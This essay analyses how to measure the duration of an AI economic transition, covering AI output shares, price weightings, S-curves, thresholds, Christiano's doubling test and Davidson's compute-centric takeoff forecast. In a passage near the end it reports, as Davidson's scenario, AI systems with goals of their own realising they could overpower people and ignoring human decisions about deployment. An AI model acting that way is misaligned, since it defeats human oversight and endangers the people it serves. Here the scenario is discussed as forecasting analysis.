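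The task figures are much less certain than the income figures. Jones and Tonetti had OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far businesses had automated each one in each decade. If the true pace of automation was half what the tool reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Even at half the reported pace, though, the machines' share of tasks would still have grown by much more than their share of income.

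Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, and the results depend heavily on what happens to the last few tasks. If machines can eventually do everything, capital's share of income goes to 100%. If people keep 3% of tasks forever, capital's share goes to zero. If people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never disappears, capital's share stays near 36%, or 38% in the updated version that Jones presented in May (*A.I. and Our Economic Future*, 2026). When Jones and Tonetti assume that automation continues at its historical pace, the growth paths of the three economies are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. So even if AI is doing most tasks, we can't infer that its share of current spending will ever reach 90%.

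Their most extreme example is cognitive work that can be done remotely on a computer, which they put at about a third of GDP. If AI becomes infinitely productive at all of it and nothing else changes, then with an elasticity of 0.3, total output rises by only 18%, because output still depends on the other two thirds. The price of cognitive work falls to zero, so AI's share of current spending is zero, although its share of the original work is one third. This is very close to robo's scenario, in which remote workers are free and human physical work is valuable.

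In the working paper version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones argues that growth can accelerate only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. Jones adds that weak links may make the dangers arrive sooner, since breaking a single link, such as the financial system, can do great damage.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a response to Jones and Tonetti, questions how long the weak links will last. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas make machines better at all tasks together, but real companies have strong reasons to direct research at their bottlenecks. The model also has no separate category for AI systems that work like digital employees, and its parameters come from decades when no such systems existed. These criticisms matter for the AI share because scarce human tasks are expensive and therefore profitable to automate. If companies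 direct research at those tasks, AI's share of current spending could recover much sooner than in the simulations. Research would do less to automate work that customers want a person to do, such as playing professional sport, one of Jones and Tonetti's own examples.

### The trouble with old prices

The share at starting prices avoids the Baumol effect, but it has a serious weakness of its own. US government statisticians used to calculate real GDP, meaning GDP adjusted for price changes, by valuing every year's output at the prices of one base year. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, worked out how fast the US economy would have grown in 1998 under this method with different base years:

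| Base year for prices | US growth in 1998 |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 4.5% |
| 1990 | 6.5% |
| 1980 | 18.8% |
| 1970 | 37.4% |

Products that people buy in rapidly growing quantities tend to be getting cheaper, so old prices exaggerate their importance, and older prices exaggerate it more. Computers made this problem much worse, because an ordinary computer from 1998 would have been extremely expensive at 1970 prices. AI output that becomes cheap would have the same effect. In the earlier table, AI's share at starting prices jumps to 90% before AI has taken on any new tasks.

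Since 1996, American statisticians have calculated growth from each year to the next using only those two years' prices, then multiplied the yearly growth rates together. This method, called chaining, makes the growth rate independent of the base year. But the chained parts of the economy no longer add up to the chained total, so dividing a part by the total does not give a true share. Whelan shows that doing this with the US figures would misleadingly suggest that information-processing equipment made up more than half of all real equipment investment. Dividing chained AI output by chained GDP would be the same mistake.

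The share of original work is a better way to look back, because it does not rise merely when AI produces more of something it already made. But it depends on the starting year. With the work of 1800 as the base, farm machines alone would have pushed the machine share a long way towards 90%. The best starting year is shortly before AI begins to spread, and observers should fix it in advance so that nobody can choose the year that gives the answer they want.

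### Work that had no earlier price

AI may do some work that no person could have done at any price. This work has no value in the starting year because nobody was selling it. Feldstein (2017) writes in *Underestimating the Real Growth of GDP, Personal Income and Productivity* that it is enormously difficult to account for changes in quality in official statistics, and even harder to account for the value of new goods and services.

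Suppose an economy's original work is still worth $100, and AI now does $30 of it. AI also designs a medicine that no human team could have designed, and the medicine adds $50 of value. AI's share of original work is 30%. Its share at current prices is $80 out of $150, or 53%. The share of original work is lower here because it leaves out the medicine.

In theory, the medicine's price in the starting year is the lowest price at which nobody would have bought it, but market data don't include that price. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues' GDP-B project surveys people about how much they would need to be paid to give up new products, especially free software. If patients would need $200 to give up the medicine, AI's share appears to be $230 out of $300, or 77%. But this undervalues the older goods, because people would also want far more than the market price to give up bread or clean water.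 A survey therefore has to cover the old goods as well as the new one.

Jones and Tonetti avoid the problem by using a fixed list of tasks that people have always done and treating inventions as new ways of doing them. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. On such a list, the new medicine would be a better way of treating the sick, a task that already has a price in the base year. This works well when an invention serves an old purpose, but it hides what is new, because a cure for a fatal disease would count for no more than the ineffective treatment it replaced.

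### Trammell's case against real GDP

Trammell thinks that no price index, however careful, could solve all of this. He said on the Epoch AI podcast that "real GDP is not a quantity", meaning that it does not measure any single thing that an economy has more or less of.

*GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) explains that statisticians calculate growth by averaging the growth rates of all goods, weighting each by its share of spending. If people spend 20% of their money on one good and its quantity grows by 1%, it adds 0.2% to growth. The result behaves like a real quantity only if everyone has the same tastes and people divide their budgets the same way as they become richer. Neither condition is true. For example, a billionaire spends a far smaller share of their income on basic food than someone who is starving.

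Without those conditions, the order of events changes the total. Trammell imagines an economy that produces only food, in quantities that grow by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows by 1% a year. People are better off, because they have as much food as before and music as well. But food becomes more and more plentiful relative to music, so people spend a growing share of their money on music, and the economy's measured growth rate falls from 5% towards 1%. If the quartets later disappear, people have the same amount of food as if quartets had never been invented, but real GDP is lower.

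On the podcast, Trammell imagines an economy in which people consume nothing but horses. If an index doubles whenever people have twice as much of everything, enough horses will raise it above any level, including that of a middle-class American today, even though many people would prefer the American's life to any number of horses.

Trammell thinks going back to fixed prices would not solve the problem. If someone turned the oceans into orange juice, output measured at the old price of juice would rise enormously, but the world would only be a strange place with free orange juice. Trammell also doubts that any single index will suit every purpose. Energy use may be the best guide to how quickly civilisation consumes the universe's resources, while real GDP growth may be a reasonable guide to how fast life seems to be changing.

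This argument is a weaker objection to the AI share than to real GDP. AI's share at current prices compares two amounts of money from the same year, so the order of past events cannot affect it. It also reaches 100% if AI does everything, even if the Baumol effect then continues among the goods that AI makes, as Trammell thinks it could. The argument applies more strongly to the share at starting prices, because AI could push that share close to 100% just by making a vast amount of one old product, like the orange juice.

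Goods whose supply cannot grow, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts and "the human touch", pose a related difficulty. Trammell estimates a chance of about one in three that such goods will permanently hold back measured growth before it has risen more than tenfold. If people in a rich future spend most of their money on being looked after by other people, AI's share of current spending will stay low however capable AI is. If they spend it on access to beaches, AI's share will depend on how statisticians attribute the value of beaches, which nobody produced.

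### Reporting two weightings

Observers should publish at least two AI shares, one at current prices and one of original work, and calculate a transition duration from each. Suppose AI's share of original work passes 10% in 2032 and 90% in 2046, while its share at current prices passes 10% in 2034 and is still only 40% in 2050. The transition takes 14 years when measured by original work, but is still unfinished in 2050 when measured at current prices. Both results are correct, but quoting only one would mislead readers.

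When the share of original work is much higher than the share at current prices, AI has taken over a lot of work and made it cheap. People then work mostly on the tasks that AI cannot do, and may be well paid for them. Jones notes that radiologists are more numerous and better paid today than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them. Reading scans is only part of their job. Jones expects wages to fall when AI can do every part of a job, and gives Uber drivers as an example.

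An economy can depend heavily on AI even when AI's share at current prices is low. In the second row of the table with 100 tasks, AI receives 0.14% of spending. If it stopped working and people immediately took back its ten tasks, total output would fall by about 19%. If people had forgotten how to do those tasks, the economy in the model would produce nothing, because it needs all of them.

AI's share at current prices can also be well above its share of the original work. One possible reason is that AI earns much of its money from things nobody did before, like the medicine. Another is that AI does only a few of the old tasks but people now spend far more on them. Listing AI's largest sources of value added would show which explanation is right. If new products are the reason, many people may still be in their old jobs even though AI dominates the economy.

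Changes in the gap are informative too. If AI's share of original work is constant while its share at current prices falls, AI is getting cheaper at what it already does without moving into new work. If its share at current prices then starts rising quickly, AI is probably taking over tasks that used to be bottlenecks, and the people who earned high wages for those tasks are likely to lose work next.

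The share of original work can also move suddenly for reasons that have little to do with AI's abilities. Trammell gives an example from Pamela Mishkin, then a researcher at OpenAI, who had to explain something to him in an email and then discuss it on a call. An AI might have written the email faster, but Mishkin would have had to study its wording before the call, so writing it herself was quicker. An AI that can do only one of two linked tasks may therefore do neither. Once it can do both, it may take over both at once, and the share of original work will jump after years of little change.

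## Choosing the start, the end and the clock

With a counting rule and a set of prices, observers can calculate one AI share for each year. To turn those shares into a transition duration, they must also choose where to start, where to stop and what kind of time to count. How much these choices matter depends on how the AI share changes between the two points.

### Why steady growth produces an S-curve

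Let A be the value of AI's output and H the value of human output, both at fixed prices. The AI share p is then A ÷ (A + H). Suppose A grows faster than H by a constant rate g, compounded continuously. The share can't grow exponentially for long, because it can't exceed 100%. The ratio of A to H has no such limit, and it equals p ÷ (1 − p), which statisticians call the odds. If the ratio is R at the outset, then after t years

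p ÷ (1 − p) = R × e^(gt)

Plotted against time, p follows an S-shaped path called a logistic curve. It climbs slowly at first, fastest at 50%, and slowly again near the top. At a share of 10% the odds are 1 to 9, and at 90% they are 9 to 1, so the ratio has to grow 81-fold in between. At rate g this takes

transition duration = ln(81) ÷ g ≈ 4.39 ÷ g

Suppose AI output triples every year while human output stays the same. Then g is ln(3), or about 1.1, and the transition takes exactly four years, because 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81.

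| Year | AI output | Human output | Total | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 | $90 | $100 | 10% |
| 1 | $30 | $90 | $120 | 25% |
| 2 | $90 | $90 | $180 | 50% |
| 3 | $270 | $90 | $360 | 75% |
| 4 | $810 | $90 | $900 | 90% |

AI output grows at the same rate throughout, but the AI share rises by 15 percentage points in the first year, 25 in each of the next two and 15 in the last. Someone who looked only at the share might conclude that AI growth had sped up and then slowed.

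For a given start and end, the length of the transition depends only on the gap between the growth rates of AI and human output. If AI output grows by 30% a year and human output by 2%, the ratio of AI to human output grows by about 27% a year and the transition takes 18 years. If the ratio grows by 10% a year, the transition takes 46 years.

These figures use starting prices. In the earlier model with two goods and an elasticity of substitution of 2, the spending ratio grows at g/2, so the four-year transition takes eight years when measured at current prices.

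### How the thresholds change the answer

Baumann offers 10% and 90% only as an example. Other pairs give very different durations for the same events:

| Start and end | Growth needed in the ratio | Duration if AI output triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 80% | 16-fold | 2.5 years |
| 10% to 90% | 81-fold | 4 years |
| 5% to 95% | 361-fold | 5.4 years |
| 1% to 99% | 9,801-fold | 8.4 years |

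AI's share never reaches 100%, because people still produce their $90 however much AI produces. An end point of 100% makes sense only for something that can run out, such as a list of tasks.

If g is constant, a fixed factor converts between any two pairs of thresholds. Going from 1% to 99%, for example, always takes about 2.1 times as long as going from 10% to 90%. The choice of thresholds therefore cannot change which of two transitions is faster, but it can if g varies. Suppose one transition takes six years from 10% to 20%, one year from 20% to 80% and one year from 80% to 90%, while another takes one year, five years and one year over the same stretches. The first is slower from 10% to 90%, taking eight years against seven, but five times as fast from 20% to 80%, taking one year against five.

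Wide thresholds, such as 1% and 99%, are also harder to date. Suppose observers know the AI share to within half a percentage point either way. In the tripling example, the share takes about a year to rise from 0.5% to 1.5%, so the date it passes 1% is uncertain by about a year. It takes only about five weeks to rise from 9.5% to 10.5%, so the date it passes 10% is uncertain by about five weeks. The date it passes 99% is uncertain in the same way as the date it passes 1%.

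A consistent bias does much less harm. If one observer always puts the ratio of AI output to human output at half what another does, the first observer's threshold dates both come about seven and a half months later, but the duration is the same. Even the tenfold disagreements about joint work described earlier would leave the duration unchanged if they stayed tenfold throughout. They probably won't, because assistance matters most near the start. An observer who ignores assistance will date the start too late by a wider margin than the end, and so report too short a transition.

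Starting the clock at 10% may leave out a lot that has already happened. Oil companies began commercial production in the 1860s, but oil took about 50 years to reach 10% of the energy market and another 30 to reach 25%, according to Penn State's *Energy Transitions*. A 10% start excludes those first 50 years. In the tripling example, the share passes 0.1% more than four years before it passes 10%, so this early period is as long as the transition itself.

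Observers can use that early period to forecast the later one. If g is constant, the share takes about 1.8 times as long to go from 10% to 90% as it took to go from 1% to 10%. A share that took five years to climb from 1% to 10% would then need about nine more to reach 90%. The default pair is a reasonable compromise for the headline figure, but observers should also publish the date the share passed 1%, with its wider margin of error.

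### What the two halves reveal

Baumann's comparison of the time from 10% to 50% with the time from 50% to 90% works because the curve is symmetrical. Each half requires the ratio to grow ninefold, which takes two years in the tripling example. A shorter second half therefore means that g has risen.

In the earlier example, AI's share took ten years to go from 10% to 50% and five to go from 50% to 90%, so the ratio of AI output to human output grew by about 25% a year in the first half and 55% in the second. But AI output may not have accelerated. Suppose AI output grows by 50% a year throughout, while human output is steady until AI's share reaches 50% and then shrinks by 20% a year as people leave their jobs. The first half then takes 5.4 years and the second 3.5. An observer has to look at the two outputs separately to find out why the second half was shorter.

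Researchers can look for acceleration before AI's share reaches 90%. When g is constant, the odds grow exponentially, so their logarithm plotted against time is a straight line. If the line bends upwards, g is rising and the transition is accelerating.

### An older yardstick for new technologies

Researchers who study how new technologies replace old ones have used the stretch from 10% to 90% for decades. In 1971, Fisher and Pry proposed the S-curve as a model of one technology taking over another's market. Dattee, FitzPatrick and Weil, in *The dynamics of technological substitutions*, list its assumptions: many advances are new ways of meeting an old need, new methods often replace old ones completely, and the new method's share grows in proportion to how much of the old remains. If s(t) is now the new technology's market share and k is a constant, their equation is

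ds/dt = k × s × (1 − s)

This is the same curve as before, with k in place of g.

Fisher and Pry called the time from a 10% share to a 90% share the "takeover time". They fitted the model to 17 substitutions, which Peterka and Fleck reproduce in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (1978). The takeover times ranged from about eight years, for detergent replacing soap in Japan, to 58 years, for both synthetic fibres and synthetic rubber replacing their natural counterparts.

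Peterka and Fleck also offer a reason why g might be constant. Suppose producers expand by reinvesting their profits, and each extra unit of yearly capacity costs $100. The old method costs $60 per unit of output and the new one $40. If the product sells for $70, the old producers earn $10 per unit and can grow by 10% a year, while the new ones earn $30 and can grow by 30%. If the price drops to $65, the growth rates become 5% and 25%. The gap is 20 points either way, because the price cancels out:

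g = (old unit cost − new unit cost) ÷ investment per unit of capacity

With these numbers g is 0.2, and the takeover lasts 22 years.

The derivation assumes that the cost advantage stays constant and that no producer gets a steady supply of outside money. Either assumption could fail for AI. If AI keeps getting cheaper relative to people, g rises. Outside investment can also push growth above what profits would pay for, until the investors stop funding it. In Fisher and Pry's data, for example, synthetic rubber departed from the smooth curve during the Second World War, when a large effort went into replacing natural rubber.

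Still, extending the straight lines has sometimes produced good forecasts. The physicist Cesare Marchetti used trends from before 1940 to forecast oil's share of US energy use, and Peterka and Fleck report that the forecast was accurate to within one percent up to 1970. Dattee and colleagues criticize the classical models for treating the new technology as unchanging while it spreads, which is plainly wrong for AI. The models also leave out the "sailing ship effect", in which makers of the old technology respond to the threat by improving it, which delays its replacement.

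Grubler (1997), in *Time for a Change*, applied the same yardstick to a wide range of changes in the United States:

| Change | Time from 10% to 90% | Percentage of what |
|---|---|---|
| Cars replacing horses | 12 years | The two together |
| Canals | 31 years | The network's maximum length |
| Railways | 55 years | The network's maximum length |
| Surfaced roads | 64 years | The network's maximum length |

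Of the four figures, only the one for cars resembles an AI share, because cars and horses competed for the same work. The canal network reached 90% of its greatest length, about 4,000 miles, but this doesn't measure how much of the country's freight went by canal. Any network that stops growing reaches 90% of its maximum, even if it was never important.

Suppose the AI share levels off at 40%. Using the method Grubler applied to canals, the transition runs from 4% to 36% and might take ten years, but by Baumann's method it never finishes. Those ten years are therefore not comparable with a forecast for the full transition. Grubler, Wilson and Nemet (2016) discuss this kind of problem in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, a reply to Benjamin Sovacool, who had asked how long energy transitions take.

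With that caution, the historical durations give a rough sense of scale. Grubler collected two samples of technological, economic and social changes in the United States. Durations averaged 57.5 years in the sample of 117 cases and 41 years in the sample of 265, but they ranged from a few years to two or three centuries. The most common were between 15 and 30 years. Broad changes took longest. For example, American workers took some 200 years to move from farms to factories and then to services. Grubler concludes that changes this sweeping will never take only weeks or months.

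A four-year transition would be three times as fast as the switch from horses to cars, and would affect the whole economy instead of one kind of transport. That looks less impossible given Grubler's explanation for the 12 years, which is that horses and cars both had working lives of about 10 to 12 years, so owners could switch when they needed a replacement anyway. Catalytic converters, which also spread as cars were replaced, took 12 years too. Robots that replace expensive machinery may have to wait for it to wear out, but AI that works through existing computers does not.

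### Calendar time, economic time and political time

The measurements so far use calendar years, which Baumann calls physical time. He doubts that this is always the right clock, because the world might be moving 20 times faster when powerful AI arrives, for instance through brain emulation or biological enhancement. A one-year transition could then contain as many events as 20 years do now. Baumann cares about how much happens during the transition, so he proposes two other clocks to measure it.

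Economic time measures time by growth in the world economy. Baumann assumes that output now doubles about every 20 years, so one economic year is growth of about 3.5%, and a transition during which output quadruples lasts 40 economic years. In the tripling example, total output grows from $100 to $900, which is about 3.2 doublings, or about 63 economic years.

*Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post that lists past doublings of world output, shows output doubling between 1940 and 1960, again by 1975 and again by 1995. The last ninefold increase therefore took from 1940 until almost 2000. The number of years that a given amount of growth represents depends on when someone makes the conversion. The doubling that ended in 1860 took about 100 years, so an observer at that time would have equated the same ninefold growth with more than 300 years at that pace.

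Economic time gives a different picture of the two halves:

| Part of the transition | Calendar time | Growth in total output | Economic time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 50% | 2 years | 1.8-fold | 17 years |
| 50% to 90% | 2 years | 5-fold | 46 years |

The second half is much longer in economic time even though AI has neither sped up nor slowed down. Baumann's test for acceleration therefore needs to measure time in calendar years.

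Economic time is also a poor measure of speed. If human output is constant, its share of the total falls from 90% to 10% only when the total becomes nine times as large. The transition then takes 63 economic years whether it lasts four calendar years or four hundred. If human output doubles every 20 years, a four-year transition lasts 67 economic years and a 40-year one lasts 103, so a tenfold difference in calendar time becomes a difference of about 50% in economic time. This supports Baumann's guess that the takeoff could be quite fast in physical time but much slower in economic time, though partly for the trivial reason that the growth AI causes counts as time passing.

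Observers could measure how long people have to respond by counting only growth from causes other than the AI transition. If the rest of the economy grows at its usual 3.5% a year, the four-year transition lasts four economic years. If emulations have sped up the rest of the world 20 times, it lasts 80 economic years. Emulated officials might have that long to think, but anyone with an ordinary brain would still have four years. Baumann notes that economic time also stops working as a measure if the economy shrinks or stagnates.

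Political time measures change in the relative power of individuals, institutions and values. A transition that lasts ten years in political time brings ten times as much of this change as an average year does today. Baumann thinks economic growth might be a good proxy for political change but isn't sure. Politics could lag behind a sudden boom, and an economic collapse could cause much political change while economic time ran backwards.

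Nobody has a unit for political time, and Baumann points out in a footnote that converting political change into years depends on how power shifts. If power shifts steadily in one direction, ten times the usual yearly change corresponds to ten ordinary years. If each year's shift is random, gains and losses partly cancel out and the total grows only with the square root of time, so the same amount of change corresponds to 100 ordinary years.

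Grubler came close to a usable index by calculating the average speed of all the changes under way in his sample each year, including social ones such as rising literacy and falling infant mortality. For the United States since 1800, this average rose and fell by a factor of two or more, with peaks around 1840, 1912 and 1970. An "average year" in 1930, near a low point, would be a very different unit from one in 1970. The index also measures how quickly practices spread, and practices can change a lot while the same people stay in charge.

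Calendar years are the best choice for the headline duration. Elections, court cases and the training of new workers take calendar time, and observers can measure calendar time without any theory of growth or power. Economic time is a useful second figure because it shows how much richer the world became during the transition. Political time is worth describing in words, especially since Baumann thinks the struggle for power could continue for centuries after AI comes to dominate the economy.

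### Christiano's doubling test

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a well-known alternative in 2018 that uses only the growth of total output. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The same should hold for other pairs of intervals, such as eight years and two.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the general version to estimates of past world output. It interpreted the rule as requiring the longer doubling to finish before the shorter one begins. It found only two apparent exceptions, both before 3000 BC, and the earlier one coincides with the start of agriculture. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore be the first such event in about 5,000 years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on that analysis, later objected to using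 GDP to measure takeoff at all.

The forum post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that even gradual progress in AI could fail the test, because AI output that grows much faster than everything else stays too small to affect GDP until just before it takes over. A reply under the post connects the test to the AI share. The reply appears to be by Christiano, because its writer recalls giving fast takeoff a 30% chance, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano put the chance at about one in three.

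The reply adds AI output to human output and supposes that AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, so the doubling begins when the AI share is 50%. In the table at the start of this section, this happens from year 2 to year 3, when the total rises from $180 to $360. The reply calls this the "perfect complements model", which must be a slip for perfect substitutes, because addition works only if AI output can replace human output. If the two were perfect complements, like left and right shoes, more AI output would be useless without more human output.

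Whether this takeoff is slow depends on the four years before the doubling. Four years before AI output reaches $90, it is $90 ÷ 81, or about $1.11. World output therefore grows from $91.11 to $180, a factor of 1.98. That is about 1% short of doubling, so the takeoff just counts as fast. If human output grows by as little as 0.4% a year, the takeoff counts as slow. According to the reply, too, human growth on top of AI's contribution makes output more than double over the four years.

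The same calculation works for other growth rates, again with constant human output:

| AI output each year | Time from 10% to 90% | AI share when the first one-year doubling begins | World output over the previous four years | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 6.3 years | No one-year doubling | – | Slow |
| Grows 2.5-fold | 4.8 years | 67% | Grows 2.85-fold | Slow |
| Triples | 4 years | 50% | Grows 1.98-fold | Fast, barely |
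| Quadruples | 3.2 years | 33% | Grows 1.50-fold | Fast |
| Grows tenfold | 1.9 years | 11% | Grows 1.12-fold | Fast |

In this model, the boundary between slow and fast is a transition lasting almost exactly four years. Later in the thread, a commenter imagined AI's value doubling each year until GDP doubled within a year. The first row shows that GDP can't double within a year here, because human output doesn't double along with AI's.

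Under a yes-or-no test, two people could disagree about whether takeoff will be fast while expecting durations only a few months apart. If AI output grows 2.9-fold a year, the transition lasts 4.1 years and the takeoff counts as slow, while 3.1-fold growth shortens the transition to 3.9 years and makes the takeoff fast. The reply raises the probability of a fast takeoff to 40–50%, but puts almost all of that probability on scenarios close to the boundary.

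According to the reply, several things will probably slow the real transition compared with this model. AI and people may produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone. Computers and other capital may grow more slowly than AI's abilities, and investment cannot keep rising as quickly once it is enormous. The first of these alone could change the result. Suppose the elasticity of substitution is 2 and AI output still triples every year. World output then roughly quadruples in the four years before its first one-year doubling, so the takeoff is clearly slow. The AI share at current prices also indicates a slow takeoff, since its transition now takes eight years instead of four.

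A commenter in the thread thought such gains from working together would be small enough to ignore. The commenter cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a process limits how much speeding up the rest can help. If an AI has to wait for a person at every step, firms will gain far more by removing the person than by making the AI faster.

The reply also mentions reasons to expect acceleration. Most AI systems might work on AI research, where relatively few people work today, so AI could speed up its own progress once it did the work of millions of people. In a world with a few billion workers, AI's share might be only about 0.1% at that point. The growth rate g would then start to rise long before the clock starts at 10%. If g kept rising, a forecast based on the climb from 1% to 10% would overestimate the remaining time.

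One clear advantage of Christiano's test over the AI share is that nobody has to decide which output AI produced. But the test counts growth from any other source equally, including a boom driven by brain emulations. It also still has the problem of prices. According to the reply, some ways of measuring output will probably show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending largely on how much value they assign to AI research compared with other intellectual work.

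## Choosing between what AI does and what it could do

The AI share counts work that AI systems actually do. Baumann suggested using the potential share instead if AI can do much more than people let it do. The potential share is the fraction of economic activity that AI could take over if people deployed it. It can pass 10% and 90% many years before the AI share does, so a transition duration means little unless its author says which share it refers to.

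Tom Davidson, who forecast AI progress for the funder Open Philanthropy, separates two speeds in the post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. "Capabilities takeoff" is how quickly AI's abilities improve, and "impact takeoff" is how quickly AI's effect on some part of the world grows. The potential share tracks capability, and the AI share tracks impact.

### What "could" includes

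Baumann does not say what deploying AI would involve. It might require a company to reorganise its offices or buy chips that nobody has made yet. The fullest definition is in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), the report that Davidson's post accompanies. Davidson asks how long AI will take to go from being able to "readily" automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020.

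A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does. Even a plumber's job includes cognitive tasks, such as making sense of what the plumber sees. "Readily" means that organisations would also find it profitable to make the changes that AI needs, and could finish them within a year if they made them a priority. If AI could run a hospital's records only after five years of rebuilding, that work does not yet count.

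How much work AI could automate also depends on how many copies can run. Suppose the world employs a million translators and an AI translates as well as any of them, but the available chips can run only 200,000 copies. The AI is capable of doing every translator's job but could automate only 20% of them. If the same chips could also be used for accounting, counting their full capacity toward both occupations would overstate how much work AI could automate.

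Weighting tasks by their 2020 value makes this measure a share of the original work, so the share does not shrink when AI makes a task cheaper. Davidson calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. AI could pass 5% through a few isolated successes, such as automated driving, while at 50% it might already be transforming the world. World GDP is about $100 trillion and workers earn about half of it, so automating 20% of their work would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year. At the end point, AI could replace all human cognitive output, and Davidson thinks it could very likely disempower humanity permanently.

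This range has different thresholds from Baumann's and also leaves out physical work. If cognitive tasks make up 70% of the value of all work, AI that can do all of them has a potential share of only 70%. To apply Davidson's definition to the whole economy, an observer should add physical tasks and keep the conditions about profit, time and copies. The observer should ignore legal bans and developers' decisions to withhold AI, because otherwise a ban would lower the potential share, which is meant to include what AI could do without the ban.

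### How Davidson reaches three years

Davidson treats the climb as a distance to cover at a certain speed. The distance is measured in "effective compute", which combines the amount of computation in training an AI system with the quality of the algorithms:

effective compute = software quality × computation per dollar × dollars spent

If software and chips each become twice as good and developers spend 2.5 times as much, effective compute rises tenfold. Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, or four tenfold increases. He considers anything from one to eight tenfold increases plausible.

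The speed depends on how much AI helps with AI research. As AI takes over research tasks, algorithms and chips improve faster, which produces AI that can take over more research tasks. If AI does 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research, researchers can spend all their time on the other 80%, which alone would speed up progress by a factor of 1.25. The companion post estimates a factor of about 1.3 at that point, and about 1.8 if AI does 40% of the tasks. Davidson's estimate of the duration changes a great deal as he adds each part of the model:

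| Calculation | Time from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple estimate with no help from AI: four steps at half a step a year | 8 years |
| Full model with no help from AI | 12 years |
| Full model with AI helping in research and the economy | 5 years |
| Median when the inputs are uncertain | 4 years |
| Median when AI research may also be easier to automate than other work | 3 years |

Uncertainty shortens the median because the gap can't be large if AI that does everything turns out to need little computation. One in ten of the final simulations took less than 0.8 years, and one in ten took more than 12.5 years.

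Davidson then used his judgement to adjust the results for sudden jumps in AI's ability and for delays that the model omits. He put the chance of a climb lasting under a year at about 25% and under ten years at about 80%. If AI improves without sudden jumps, he put the chances at about 15% for under one year and 60% for under five.

The size of the gap is the weakest part of the calculation. One argument for a small gap compares people with chimpanzees. Human brains have about three times as many synapses, and chimpanzees perhaps could not do 20% of cognitive tasks however well they were trained. Tripling the size of an AI model, along with its training data, takes only about ten times as much computation. But this comparison puts intelligence on a single scale, and Davidson admits it ignores uneven abilities, the problem that led Baumann to reject "human-level" AI. Machines may already have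 taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, using methods that leave them far from able to do the rest. AI could do the same with 20% of today's tasks and then be stuck for a long time.

### What has changed since 2023

Davidson's forecast is now old. His median date for AI that could do all cognitive tasks was 2043, and in the companion post he thought such AI unlikely by 2030. He assumed that training it with 2020 algorithms would take about 10^36 operations. If the true number were 100,000 times smaller, he calculated, the chance of a climb lasting under a year would rise from about 25% to about 40%, and the chance of one lasting under three years would rise from 50% to 70%. By his reasoning, evidence that powerful AI is easier to build than he assumed is also evidence for a faster transition.

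Much of the later evidence suggests an earlier and faster transition. By early 2025, effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year, while the interactive version of the model had assumed about 2.5-fold. With the faster growth rate and a lower training requirement, the model puts full automation around 2030 instead of around 2040. The rise in automation from 20% to 100% then takes two to three years instead of four.

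In April 2026 Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek published a working paper on when automating AI research produces explosive growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites that paper and still lists measuring the conditions for self-sustaining acceleration as future work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading AI companies.

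### Why impact may be slower than capability

In the companion post, Davidson tentatively expects that AI will take about ten years to go from actual use in 20% of economic tasks to use in more than 95%, if it does what people want. He did not mean his three-year figure as a forecast of the AI share. Computers and the internet took decades to affect economic growth noticeably. Workers and organisations that AI would replace will try to block it, and people will hesitate to hand over important decisions even when AI has a good safety record.

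Davidson also describes ways impact could suddenly catch up by growing faster than capability. An AI company might prefer to use its best systems to build better ones, and start selling them widely only when that is no longer worthwhile. Superhuman AI might also find honest ways around obstacles, such as convincing regulators that it can cure diseases. If AI systems have goals of their own and realise that together they can overpower people, they could ignore human decisions about deployment.

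Davidson put about a 15% chance on AI adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy before some AI could disempower humanity. That sum corresponds to about 6% of cognitive tasks. In that case, the AI share would still be below 10% when AI became able to disempower humanity, so a clock based on the AI share would not have started. A clock based on the potential share probably would have, because he expects AI to be able to do at least 60% of cognitive tasks by then.

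### GATE: deployment wherever it pays

Economic models explicitly link the two shares. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the world economy using Davidson's gap in effective compute. Across that gap, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points to the share of tasks that AI can do. For example, if AI can do 20% of tasks at the bottom of a 10,000-fold gap, each tenfold increase adds 20 percentage points, reaching 100% at the top.

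The technical paper, also called *GATE* (2025), describes how potential work becomes actual work. The number of "digital workers" on a task, who work alongside people, is the computation available for the task divided by the computation needed to match one person. An imaginary planner decides how much to invest in chips, research and other capital to make households as well off as possible over time, and uses AI wherever the benefits exceed the costs. The paper assumes that rapid investment in chips is expensive, but that no law forbids any use of AI and no company keeps an AI model to itself. In the standard version, people who lose a task move to another one immediately.

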